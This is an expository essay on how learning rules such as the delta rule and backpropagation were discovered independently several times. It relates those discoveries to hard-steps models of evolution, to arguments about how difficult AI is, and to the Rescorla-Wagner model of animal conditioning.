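# The repeated independent discovery of neural network learning rules

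## Learning rules and the idea of a hard step

A neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Its designers choose a learning rule, a formula that adjusts those strengths after each example so that the network improves, rather than setting them by hand. Researchers found several of the best-known learning rules more than once, in fields as distant as flight control and psychology, often without knowing of one another. These repeated discoveries raise the question of whether the rules were hard to find.

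Even when several people have independently discovered a learning rule, it is difficult to judge from successes alone how hard the rule was to find. The most developed account of why comes from the study of evolution. That account also bears on a wider argument, made by philosophers and technologists, that the evolution of human intelligence is evidence that machine intelligence is feasible. The strength of this argument depends partly on how hard the parts of a brain are to design. Learning rules are one such part, and people have tried to design them.

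### Neurons, weights and errors

An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each input by a number called the connection's weight and adds up the products. It then passes the sum through an output function, which may leave the sum unchanged or squeeze it into a range such as 0 to 1.

Suppose the owner of an ice-cream kiosk wants to forecast a day's sales with a single unit. One input is the temperature in degrees above 15 °C, and the other is 1 at weekends and 0 on weekdays. The unit starts with a weight of 4 on the temperature input and 20 on the weekend input. Its output function leaves the sum unchanged, so for a Saturday at 25 °C the unit forecasts 4 × 10 + 20 × 1 = 60 ice creams. The owner sells 80, so the error is 20. A learning rule determines which weights to change in response, and by how much.

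The gradient is a list of how much the error would change with a small change in each weight. If the owner scores a forecast by half the square of the error, each entry in the gradient is minus the error times that weight's input, which gives −200 for the temperature weight and −20 for the weekend weight. The minus signs mean that raising either weight would improve the forecast. Changing the temperature weight has ten times the effect because its input that day was ten times as large. A small step against the gradient, 0.005 of each entry, moves the weights to 5 and 20.1, and the forecast for the same Saturday rises to 70.1. On a weekday the second input is 0, so the weekend weight stays where it is. Changing each weight in proportion to the error times its input is the delta rule of 1960.

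Hot weekends may bring day-trippers who would not come for heat or a weekend alone. A single unit of this kind cannot represent that with any pair of weights on the two inputs, because a weighted sum only adds their separate effects. The owner could insert another unit between the inputs and the output that responds strongly only on hot weekend days. This is a hidden unit, meaning that it is neither an input nor an output, so no one supplies its correct value. The kiosk's books show that the forecast fell 20 short, but not what the hidden unit should have produced.

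Credit assignment means working out how much each weight contributed to an error, including the weights that feed hidden units. A brute-force method is to change one weight slightly, run the network again, record the change in the error, and repeat for every weight, but a network with a million weights then needs a million extra runs for one correction. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. Much of the dispute about difficulty concerns how people arrived at this method.

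### Hard steps in evolution

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) compared the time life on Earth took to produce a scientific civilisation, about 4 billion years, with the time the Sun burns steadily, about 10 billion years. These figures are close, although the processes behind them are not directly related. Carter asked how long evolution would need, on average, to produce observers like us. If the average were far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared much earlier. An average about equal to the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence. Carter therefore favoured an average far longer than the Sun's lifetime, with humans living on one of the rare planets where evolution went unusually fast. Observers on such planets should expect to arrive fairly late in the available time, since arriving early would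 take even more luck.

In Carter's model, each necessary evolutionary step has a constant chance λ of happening per unit of time, so its expected wait is 1/λ. Steps with short waits are nearly certain to happen and can be left out of the calculation. The remaining steps, which Carter called "critical" and later writers mostly call "hard", have expected waits longer than the time a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps with equal λ, the chance of completing them all by time t is (1 − e^(−λt))ⁿ, or roughly (λt)ⁿ when t is much shorter than 1/λ. Because this chance grows as the nth power of time, success tends to come late, with around 1/n of the habitable period left. The Sun is only about halfway through its life, so Carter allowed one or two hard steps, and suggested the genetic code and the last development of the human brain as candidates.

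Later estimates shortened the time left for life on Earth, which allows for more hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite models in which the biosphere, or at least its land plants, dies out 1 to 1.9 billion years from now.

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson used an example about locks to show that, if we see only successes, hard steps can take about the same time even when one is much harder than another. Someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials of ten numbers each, and their expected opening times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the attempts that succeed, the one-dial and two-dial locks take 0.0096 and 0.075 hours on average, close to their usual times. The three-dial lock takes 0.20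 hours. The four-dial and five-dial locks take 0.24 hours each, although the five-dial lock is ten times harder. On average, another 0.24 hours remain at the end.

This is because an hour is so short compared with the expected wait for a hard lock that, if the lock does open, it is about equally likely to have opened in any minute, whether the chance per minute was small or minuscule. The probability of any particular set of hard-step durations is proportional to the product of the λ's, and so is the probability of succeeding at all. Conditioning on success divides the first probability by the second, so the λ's cancel. Difficulty affects how often anyone succeeds, but someone who hears only of successes cannot find out how often that is. In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the finding to branching trees of possible paths.

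We can still use the times from successful attempts to tell easy locks from hard ones, and the time left over limits how many hard locks there could have been.

Mills and colleagues doubt that life on Earth passed through any hard steps. They propose that each major change followed fairly readily once the environment allowed it, for instance once there was enough oxygen. In a reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson distinguishes waiting for an enabling condition, waiting out a fixed delay, searching at a constant rate for a rare solution, and falling once into a state that may or may not be the right one. Only the long search is a hard step in Carter's sense. Hanson grants that any one known transition might have involved only waiting, but argues that if there were no hard searches, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the gaps between transitions are roughly equal to each other and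 to the time Earth has left.

### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, brought this reasoning to bear on a claim that David Chalmers and Hans Moravec, among others, had made: since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers should be able to produce it too. One version of the claim relies on rerunning evolution inside computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, beyond even a century of continued growth in computing power at the historical rate, unless cleverer search saved an enormous amount of work. They therefore fell back on what they call the argument from problem difficulty, which treats evolution's success as a sign that workable designs are not too hard to find by any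 method. It runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution managed this, the task was "non-hard" for a process of that kind.
3. If the task was non-hard for evolution, engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine as intelligent as a human.
4. If engineers do not face extreme difficulty, they will probably succeed fairly soon.
5. So engineers will build such a machine fairly soon.

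Shulman and Bostrom take the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. But the third premise, the move from evolution to engineers, needs a reason, independent of evolution, to be optimistic about human problem-solving. That optimism must be limited, because if engineers could solve problems that were extremely difficult for evolution, the appeal to evolution would be pointless.

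Most of their paper concerns the second premise, that intelligence was not hard to evolve. This premise is difficult to assess because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, simple algorithms for intelligence abound and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the other, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets does. Every civilisation in either scenario will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so this observation cannot favour one scenario over the other.

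Carter illustrated the point with someone who is losing wheat from a barn and wonders whether mice or rats are to blame. Catching a mouse in a trap is not evidence against rats if the trap is too small to hold a rat. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrast intelligence with sonar, which also evolved on Earth. Sonar's presence on Earth suggests that it is not extremely hard to evolve, because otherwise we would expect to find ourselves on a planet without it. The same inference fails for intelligence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

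How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how observers should reason. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, one reasons as if randomly drawn from all observers in some class, and our existence alone doesn't favour either scenario. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that one should favour hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. In the example above, that would multiply the odds for easy intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from so little data may seem objectionable, and they examine what the evolutionary record can add under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone.

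### What early neurons might conceal

The most useful evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. Our existence guarantees that one lineage reached human intelligence, but it guarantees nothing about octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have memory and use tools, as do crows and elephants. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was probably no extreme barrier to evolving fairly clever animals from the first nervous systems, though they add that octopus brains might use algorithms that do not scale up to anything like ours.

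The inference reaches back only to the common ancestor, which already had neurons. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once, which means they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. They doubt that other lucky background conditions, such as Earth's geology, would matter to someone designing AI. They are less dismissive of the idea that early neurons conceal "extraordinary design difficulty", because models of single neurons predict well but may still miss something important. Their comparison with eyes shows how convergence can mislead. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins and share some regulatory genes that the common ancestor already had. In the slides, Shulman raises the possibility that the hidden luck was a brain architecture that happened to be easy to extend.

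Biologists now disagree about whether neurons evolved only once. Recent evidence places comb jellies, or ctenophores, on the earliest branch of the animal tree. *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* describes two possibilities: either comb-jelly neurons arose separately, or the ancestor of all animals had neurons that sponges later lost. Detlev Arendt, who studies the evolution of nervous systems, told Scientific American that he was undecided. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, call the comb jelly's nerve nets a convergent solution to coordinating tissue, but the arrangement of the neurons could be convergent even if the cells themselves had one origin. A second origin would weaken the caveat considerably, because our existence did not require comb jellies to have neurons. It would not remove the caveat,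 because both lineages would still descend from an earlier ancestor in which the difficult chemistry might already have evolved, much as with the opsins.

A single origin would not show that a step is hard either. Mills and colleagues point out that the first lineage to acquire a trait may crowd out later ones or destroy the conditions that produced it, and that other lineages may have had the trait and died out. An amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, acquired photosynthetic bodies about 100 million years ago, separately from the capture of photosynthetic bacteria that gave plants their chloroplasts. Before biologists recognised this, they widely treated the capture that led to chloroplasts as a unique event.

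The five most popular candidates for hard steps in the survey by Mills and colleagues are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animal multicellularity and *Homo sapiens*. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue instead for the genetic code and symbolic language, where a code and the machinery for interpreting it have to emerge together. Neither list includes neurons. Shulman and Bostrom could not exclude the possibility that early neurons were hard to evolve, but they offered no positive evidence for it.

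### Hard for evolution and hard to design

Even if neurons were a hard step for evolution, an engineer might still find them easy. Carter noted that freely turning wheels seem to be absent from all living organisms, so evolution would probably take far longer than the age of the Earth to produce them, yet the simplest machines have them. Shulman adds the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. Natural selection has enormous populations and vast stretches of time, but it explores small changes to what already exists, and each change has to survive on its immediate merits. An engineer can keep a half-built wheel and finish it later, even though half a wheel would be no use to an animal.

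"Hard" has two senses here, on very different time scales. An evolutionary step is hard if its expected wait is longer than the habitable life of a planet. An invention is hard to design if we should expect it to take human researchers far longer than a few decades of effort, even with its prerequisites in place. The condition about prerequisites matters for the same reason that Hanson separates searching from waiting. A rule that sat unused until computers were fast enough to run it came into use late, but it may not have been hard to design.

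The engineering record bears directly on the second sense. Shulman and Bostrom ask computer scientists to explore how easily programming methods that do not copy evolution can reproduce what evolved designs do. Learning rules are one example, since brains change their connections with experience and researchers tried to write formulas that would let artificial networks do something similar. One can ask when these researchers started, what they lacked, how many succeeded and when.

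This record also avoids the worst of the selection effect, because people would still have been alive to report the failure if every search for a way to train hidden units had failed, whereas no one could report a failure of intelligence to evolve. Milder distortions remain, since abandoned searches leave fewer papers than successful ones. Quick success by engineers would mean that people could design a learning rule without whatever luck evolution needed to produce one. It would not show that learning rules evolved easily in neurons, just as the invention of the wheel does not show that animals could easily have evolved wheels.

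## Three views of what the rediscoveries show

People working in flight control, circuit design, rounding-error analysis, social science and psychology arrived at backpropagation or a close relative of it, most between about 1960 and the mid-1980s. There are at least three views of what this shows. On the easy-to-find view, it shows that learning rules are not hard to design. On the common-source view, the discoverers were largely applying the same mathematics to different problems, so the number of discoverers is weak evidence of how hard learning rules are to design. On the wrong-rule view, backpropagation may well have been easy to find, but the question is how hard it is to find a different rule.

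Nobody seems to have published a well-known argument that uses the history of backpropagation to draw conclusions about how difficult AI is, so the three views have to be assembled from premises that people have defended, often while writing about something else. Some of these people defended premises used in more than one view.

### The easy-to-find view

The case runs as follows:

1. Several people in different fields found backpropagation without knowing of one another's work.
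2. Few people were looking for it, and they needed only a few decades.
3. If the rule had been hard to find, so many separate successes from so little searching would have been very unlikely.
4. So the rule was not hard to design, and other learning rules probably are not either.

A small calculation shows how strong the third premise can be. Suppose that researchers as a group find a rule at a constant average rate, and that one find doesn't affect the chance of another. If the average wait is 10 years, the chance of four or more finds in 30 years is about 35%. If the average wait is 1,000 years, that chance is about 3 in 100 million. Four or more finds therefore favour the shorter wait by a factor of about ten million, whereas knowing only that there was at least one find favours it by a factor of about 32. Several successes within a fixed period can thus distinguish a hard task from a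 much harder one if they really are separate, although the timing of a single success cannot, as Hanson's locks showed.

The best-known support for this view comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He called discoveries that people make separately "multiples" and those made only once "singletons". In an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons are the cases that need explaining. Citation data in *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) support his core claim but not his statistical model.

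Merton's claim fits the easy-to-find view because "hard to design" also assumes that the prerequisites are in place. But if nearly every discovery is a potential multiple, as the strongest form of the claim holds, then difficult discoveries are too, and having several discoverers does not show that a rule was easy to find. The view therefore depends heavily on its second premise, about few people and little time.

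Earlier writing about AI also treats repeated independent arrival at something as evidence that it is not very hard to reach. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec inferred from convergent evolution that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed, and that engineers could match evolution "in short order". Besides octopuses, he cited birds, which outdo all mammals except the higher primates at some kinds of learning and use brain regions that mammals lack. He compared building intelligence to building flying machines. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, and engineers with powerful enough engines surpassed them within a few decades. Moravec thought that computers of the time had about a millionth of the processing power of intelligent nervous systems, and that more power would let researchers test many schemes that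 were then impractical. His later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* described a step-by-step path to robot intelligence that "demands no great theories or insights".

Moravec counted evolution's successes, but people discovered backpropagation repeatedly, so its history could provide some of the independent support for optimism about engineers that Shulman and Bostrom asked for.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thought that engineers should in principle be much faster than evolution, because they can use their intelligence. But he also called finding the right algorithms the biggest bottleneck, wrote that no one had come close to finding them, and acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. Someone who holds the wrong-rule view could quote those passages just as fairly.

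The AI researcher Paul Christiano came closest to making the whole inference, in a comment on the blog post *Brains and backprop* (2018). Christiano had independently come up with the algorithms behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and behind generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. He called this "reasonable evidence that the ideas are natural and aren't that hard", and expected that there were many other such cases. He also guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and software tools of 2017, could plausibly have come close to the state of the art in about three years. But backpropagation was already well known by 1990, and his opinion about students from the 1970s was weaker. His argument concerns what researchers could easily add to backpropagation,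 and doesn't establish how hard backpropagation itself was to discover.

### The common-source view

Around 2003, mathematicians produced three independent proofs of a theorem about algebraic structures called Moufang loops. Whitty (2017), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, reports that all three relied on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman had worked out in 1987. Anyone counting proofs would reach three, but the work that made them possible happened once. Whitty calls this kind of earlier result an "unlocking idea". On the common-source view, backpropagation has a similar history:

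1. The discoverers all knew calculus, and many knew optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system such as a rocket as cheaply or quickly as possible. They also had digital computers, which made long gradient calculations worth doing.
2. From there, backpropagation was a short further step.
3. Arrivals that depend on the same source are not separate tests of how hard the whole route was.
4. Hindsight inflates the count, because later readers treat results as one discovery even when the people who obtained them had different aims.
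5. So the number of discoverers says little about difficulty.

Griewank's *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012) contains evidence for both this view and the easy-to-find view. Reverse mode is the general method of differentiating a computation from its output back to its inputs. Griewank lists people from various fields who suggested it from the late 1960s onwards, including himself in 1987. But he also connects it with the adjoint method of optimal control, which runs a second calculation backward in time to find how the final result depends on the starting state, and he traces that understanding to the mathematician Lev Pontryagin. The survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) describes backpropagation as essentially equivalent to reverse mode applied to a network together with the function that scores its errors. Counting many discoveries of one rule depends on this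 equivalence, which is also a reason to suspect that the discoveries have a common ancestor.

The discoveries may not have been independent even if the discoverers never met or read one another. Merton himself argued that scientists who work far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, and that the scientific Robinson Crusoe is an illusion. The effective number of arrivals, which is the count adjusted for shared sources and contact, would be a better measure than the raw count. If four finds all followed almost automatically from one advance, the effective number is close to one, and the factor of ten million in the calculation above shrinks to about 32. That would still favour a short wait, though mainly a short wait for the shared advance.

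Whitty's example of much greater separation is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers. They appeared in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Scholars who looked for contact between the two mathematical cultures concluded that the discoveries were independent. The discoverers of backpropagation, by contrast, lived in a world of common textbooks, journals and computers.

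The fourth premise, about hindsight, draws on a famous case from physics. Historians once described the conservation of energy as a simultaneous discovery by about a dozen people. Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, thought instead that separate elements of the theory had emerged in quick succession and that others soon put them together. Bowler and Morus (2020) add that a discovery is simultaneous only if everyone discovered the same thing, and these pioneers described their findings in different ways. Historians are still revising the case. *Kuhn Revisited*, presented at a conference in July 2026, enlarged Kuhn's group from 12 pioneers to 20 and arrived at a noticeably different set of causes. Similarly, someone who derived a formula for how rounding errors spread through a calculation may have written down the steps of backpropagation without realizing that those steps could train a hidden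 unit.

Defenders of the easy-to-find view can reply that shared calculus and shared computers are prerequisites, which the definition of "hard to design" excludes. This is a good reply for calculus, but the adjoint method is harder to classify. If it counts as a prerequisite, the remaining step was short and the rule was easy to design, but much of the difficulty may lie in mathematics that the count leaves out, as with Kleidman's 70 pages. If it counts as part of the discovery, several later rediscoveries applied a method that already existed.

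### The wrong-rule view

Someone could accept every premise of the easy-to-find view about backpropagation and still deny that learning in general is easy to engineer:

1. What people repeatedly found was an efficient way to compute gradients, which lets a network reduce its error by gradient descent, that is, by small steps against the gradient.
2. Brains may learn in some other way, or people and animals may have abilities that gradient descent does not provide.
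3. The ease of finding one method is weak evidence about the difficulty of finding a different one.
4. So the rediscoveries leave open whether the learning method that matters is hard to design.

John McCarthy (1976) raised an early version of this worry in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, which appeared in the same month as Moravec's essay. He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recalls McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy was judging the AI of the 1970s as a whole, so his remark supports the general idea that a crucial insight may be missing, rather than any particular complaint about gradient descent.

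The biological form of the argument depends on whether the brain uses backpropagation, and *Brains and backprop* considers both possibilities. If the brain does not use it, yet still learns better from fewer examples, then evolution found "some other remarkable algorithm" that researchers have not. If the brain does use it, researchers and evolution converged on the same solution, which would suggest that AI research is on the right track. But if evolution could not have built backpropagation out of cells, its absence from the brain would be little evidence about which method is better. One commenter objected that the important question is whether brains follow gradients by any means, since backpropagation is only one efficient way to calculate them. Another doubted that learning rules were the main obstacle and suspected that AI first needed a breakthrough in how systems represent knowledge.

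Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, recently made the other form of the argument, about abilities. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that gradient descent "will not make you generalize well". It finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the method favours the one that carries over to new situations. When a network does generalise well, Sutton credits the researchers who kept adjusting it until it did. He added that training a network on something new often ruins what it had learned before. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that his own proposed design, Oak, is out of reach because deep learning cannot yet continue reliably without such forgetting.

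Patel objected that language models had progressed from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Mathematical Olympiad problems, which looks like generalisation. Sutton answered that generalising well means choosing well among several solutions that fit the training problems, so finding the only solution that fits does not count. This makes his claim harder to test, because one would need to know what other solutions were available to the network.

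Sutton also argued that animals do not learn from examples of correct behaviour: "Squirrels don't go to school." He said that researchers know one important rule, temporal-difference learning, very well. In this method, a system learns from changes in its own predictions of future reward, and Sutton would use it to help machines pursue distant goals. But he thinks nobody has good methods for generalising or for learning continually. Even if he is right, such methods might not be hard to design. To show that they are, one would need evidence that capable people have searched for a long time with the prerequisites in place.

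### Where the predictions differ

If the easy-to-find view is right, the discoverers should have found the same rule in a meaningful sense, and at least some of them should have recognised that it could improve a system by adjusting many of its parts. If the common-source view is right, the formulas should match more closely than their purposes, and later readers should often have been the first to notice the match. The wrong-rule view depends more on how closely the delta rule matches the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, in which animals learn from the gap between an outcome and the combined prediction from all the cues present. A close match would mean that engineers had already found a rule that describes some animal learning, though not necessarily the rule that explains the abilities Sutton has in mind.

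The best test of independence is whether people discovered a learning rule while knowing little optimal control and having no contact with those who knew it well. If the easy-to-find view is right, several people should have done so. If the common-source view is right, most of the discoveries should trace back to a few teachers, papers or methods, and equally able people without access to these should usually have failed.

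The easy-to-find view also implies that serious searches were short once people had adequate computers and a reason to train hidden units. In *Backstory of Backpropagation*, Liu remains puzzled that none of the first wave of neural network researchers developed backpropagation. Liu's leading guess is bad luck, followed by a misleading picture of neurons as all-or-nothing switches. A long, well-equipped search that failed would count against the easy-to-find view, but a wait for faster machines would not. The common-source view implies that searches were short mainly for people who already knew the relevant mathematics. On the wrong-rule view, the relevant search is for the missing method, and that search continues.

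The last disagreement is about whether the rules already found are enough. The common-source view is compatible with either answer. The easy-to-find view bears on how hard AI is to build only if these rules are enough, or if the remaining ones are about as easy to find. If Sutton is right, more computing power and data will not by themselves give networks reliable continual learning. If networks trained by gradient descent acquire it without a new learning rule, his version of the wrong-rule view would be wrong, even if brains learn in a completely different way.

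## The delta rule in engineering and in animal conditioning

In 1960 the electrical engineer Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published a rule for adjusting the weights of a machine that recognised patterns. In 1972 two psychologists, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, published an equation for how animals learn to expect food or an electric shock. The two formulas are almost the same. The significance of this match depends on how the formulas differ, whether the psychologists had seen the engineers' work, and how well the equation describes animals.

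### The engineers' rule

Take a single unit whose output is the plain weighted sum of its inputs, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Someone supplies the correct output d, so the error is e = d − s. Raising the weight wᵢ by a small amount raises s by xᵢ times that amount, and lowers e equally. The derivative of e² with respect to wᵢ is therefore −2exᵢ, and a step of size μ against the gradient changes the weight by

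Δwᵢ = 2μ × e × xᵢ

Writing η for the constant 2μ gives the delta rule in its usual form, Δwᵢ = ηexᵢ.

When every weight changes in this way, the output moves by ηe(x₁² + … + xₙ²), so one step removes a fraction η(x₁² + … + xₙ²) of the error. For the ice-cream kiosk, with inputs of 10 and 1 and a rate of 0.005, that fraction is 0.505, which is why the error fell from 20 to 9.9. If the fraction is above 2, the output overshoots so far that the error grows. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) also describes the original version of the rule, in which the designer chooses the fraction directly and divides each step by the sum of the squared inputs. It gives 0.1 to 1 as the practical range for the fraction.

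Correcting one example usually makes the answer to another slightly worse. But if the steps are small, the corrections together reduce the squared error averaged over all the examples. For a linear unit, the graph of this average against the weights is a bowl with no local minima above its lowest level, so the descent cannot get stuck partway. Engineers call the rule LMS, for "least mean square", because it moves the weights toward the smallest average squared error.

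Widrow and Hoff used the rule to train ADALINE, short for "adaptive linear element". ADALINE computes a weighted sum of its inputs, one of which is always 1, and a switch then turns the sum into +1 or −1. Training uses the error in the sum, before the switch. In the early 1960s Widrow's group combined several such elements in a machine with 1,000 weights. Each weight was a "memistor", a resistor that the machine adjusted by electroplating. Engineers later made steadier use of the rule in modems and in cancelling echoes on long-distance telephone lines.

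According to Widrow and Lehr, the delta rule grew out of a principle of "minimal disturbance" rather than the derivation above. The principle was to correct the current error while disturbing earlier learning as little as possible. The smallest weight change that removes a given amount of error is always a multiple of the input pattern, and the delta rule makes exactly that change. The rule had existed for several months before anyone noticed that it followed a gradient. This is one inventor's recollection, thirty years later, but if it is right, the rule was discovered first and explained with calculus afterwards. That would count against an account in which every discoverer simply differentiated an error.

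In the same year, 1959, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt independently developed the perceptron rule, a close relative of the delta rule. It too adds a multiple of the input pattern to the weights, but it measures the error after the switch, from the unit's yes-or-no answer. A perceptron therefore doesn't change its weights when its answer is correct, however narrowly the sum fell on the right side, while an ADALINE keeps adjusting them to bring the sum closer to its target. If some set of weights sorts the examples perfectly, Rosenblatt's rule will find one, but the delta rule may not. If no such set exists, Rosenblatt's rule never settles, while the delta rule still reaches a reasonable set of weights. Where the error is measured matters again when psychologists compare networks with animals.

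### Blocking

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral cue, such as a light, signals an outcome that matters to it, such as a shock. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin showed that pairing the cue with the outcome is not enough to produce this learning, contrary to early theories. He first taught rats that a light signalled a shock, then presented the light and a tone together, followed by the same shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the tone, whereas rats that had skipped the first phase learned about it readily. Psychologists call this effect blocking, because earlier learning about the light blocks learning about the tone.

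Kamin's result suggested that animals learn from an outcome only to the extent that it surprises them. Rescorla and Wagner turned this into an equation in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (1972):

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Here Vᵢ is the strength of the association between cue i and the outcome. The salience αᵢ reflects how noticeable the cue is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and it is 0 on trials without the outcome. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on that trial. The strengths of absent cues do not change.

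Most of this was already familiar in psychology. In 1951 Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published a model in which each trial moves the probability of a response a fixed fraction of the way toward a limit. Rescorla and Wagner's important change was to sum the contributions of all the cues present into one prediction, so that the cues share one error instead of each having its own.

To see how the sum produces blocking, let the maximum be 1 and let αβ be 0.2 for both cues. On the first light-only trial the error is 1, so the light's strength rises by 0.2. On the second the error is 0.8 and the strength rises by 0.16. After ten trials it has reached 0.893. When the tone is then added, its strength is 0, so the combined prediction is still 0.893. The error is only 0.107, and each cue gains 0.021. The next trial adds 0.013 to each, and with further trials the light approaches 0.946 and the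 tone 0.054. Without the first phase, both cues would have started at 0 and approached 0.5. If each cue's strength were updated from its own separate error, the tone would have reached 0.893 in ten trials, whatever the rat had already learned about the light.

### Matching the two equations

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out in 1981 that the two rules matched. Gluck and Bower, in *Conditioning and categorization*, spell out the correspondence, which runs as follows:

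| Delta rule | Rescorla-Wagner model |
|---|---|
| Weight wᵢ | Association Vᵢ |
| Input xᵢ, either 1 or 0 | Cue i, either present or absent |
| Weighted sum s | Combined prediction ΣV |
| Correct output d | λ if the outcome occurs, 0 if it doesn't |
| Error d − s | Surprise λ − ΣV |
| Rate η | αᵢβ |

Substituting the right-hand column into the delta rule gives the Rescorla-Wagner equation, but the last row omits two complications. One is that αᵢ can differ between cues, whereas η is the same for every weight. The two rules still agree if a noticeable cue has a larger input than a faint one, specifically xᵢ = √αᵢ, and Vᵢ stands for the cue's contribution to the sum, wᵢxᵢ, rather than for the weight alone. The delta rule then changes Vᵢ by η × αᵢ × error, as the Rescorla-Wagner equation requires.

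Rescorla and Wagner allowed the learning rate β to be larger on trials with the outcome than on trials without it, but Gluck and Bower's match between their rule and the delta rule holds only if the two values are equal. Suppose a shock follows a light on half of the trials. With equal rates, the association hovers around 0.5, the true frequency. If learning from a shock is twice as fast as learning from its absence, the association hovers around 0.67, where the rises and falls balance. The Rescorla-Wagner rule then no longer minimises the average squared error, so it is similar to the delta rule but not equivalent.

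When they do match, blocking has a simple meaning in engineering terms. If light and tone always appear together, any two weights that add up to 1 predict the shock perfectly. The bowl becomes a trough with a flat floor, and every point on the floor fits the examples equally well. The delta rule moves the weights from their starting values to the nearest point on the floor. From 0.893 and 0, the nearest point is 0.946 and 0.054; from 0 and 0, it is 0.5 and 0.5. Kamin's rats thus behaved as the principle of minimal disturbance, which Widrow wanted his machines to follow, would require. They left earlier learning alone as far as the new trials allowed.

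Milin, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2020) write in *Keeping it simple* that Rescorla and Wagner "accidentally re-discovered" the engineering rule, but don't say what the two psychologists had read. The circumstances support the claim without proving it. The psychologists' equation answered a puzzle from Kamin's laboratory, and it needed only one change to a kind of formula that psychologists had used for two decades. Nine years passed before Sutton and Barto drew attention to the match, which would be odd if the equation had openly come from engineering. An indirect influence is harder to rule out, since ideas about feedback and error correction were widespread by the 1960s.

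### How well the equation describes animals

Blocking is weak evidence for the model, because Rescorla and Wagner designed the model to explain it. A better test is overexpectation. Suppose an animal learns separately that a light and a tone each signal the same shock, until both associations are close to 1. The experimenter then presents the light and tone together, followed by the usual shock. The combined prediction is 2 and the maximum is 1, so the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.2, each association falls to 0.8 on the first trial, then to 0.68, and eventually to 0.5. The animal should become less afraid of each cue even though a shock has followed it every time. If each association were updated using only its own cue's error, both would stay close to 1.

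Animals do show this decline. Dawson's *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning* (2008) lists studies that found it in rats learning to fear a shock, in rats learning about food, and in pigeons. Rescorla published the earliest of these in 1970, when the 1972 chapter was already in press, so the prediction and its first test were not clearly separate. But other researchers tested it from 1978 onwards. Dawson also credits the model with predicting several ways to undo blocking. For example, making the shock stronger when the tone first appears raises λ above what the animal already predicts, so the animal learns about the tone.

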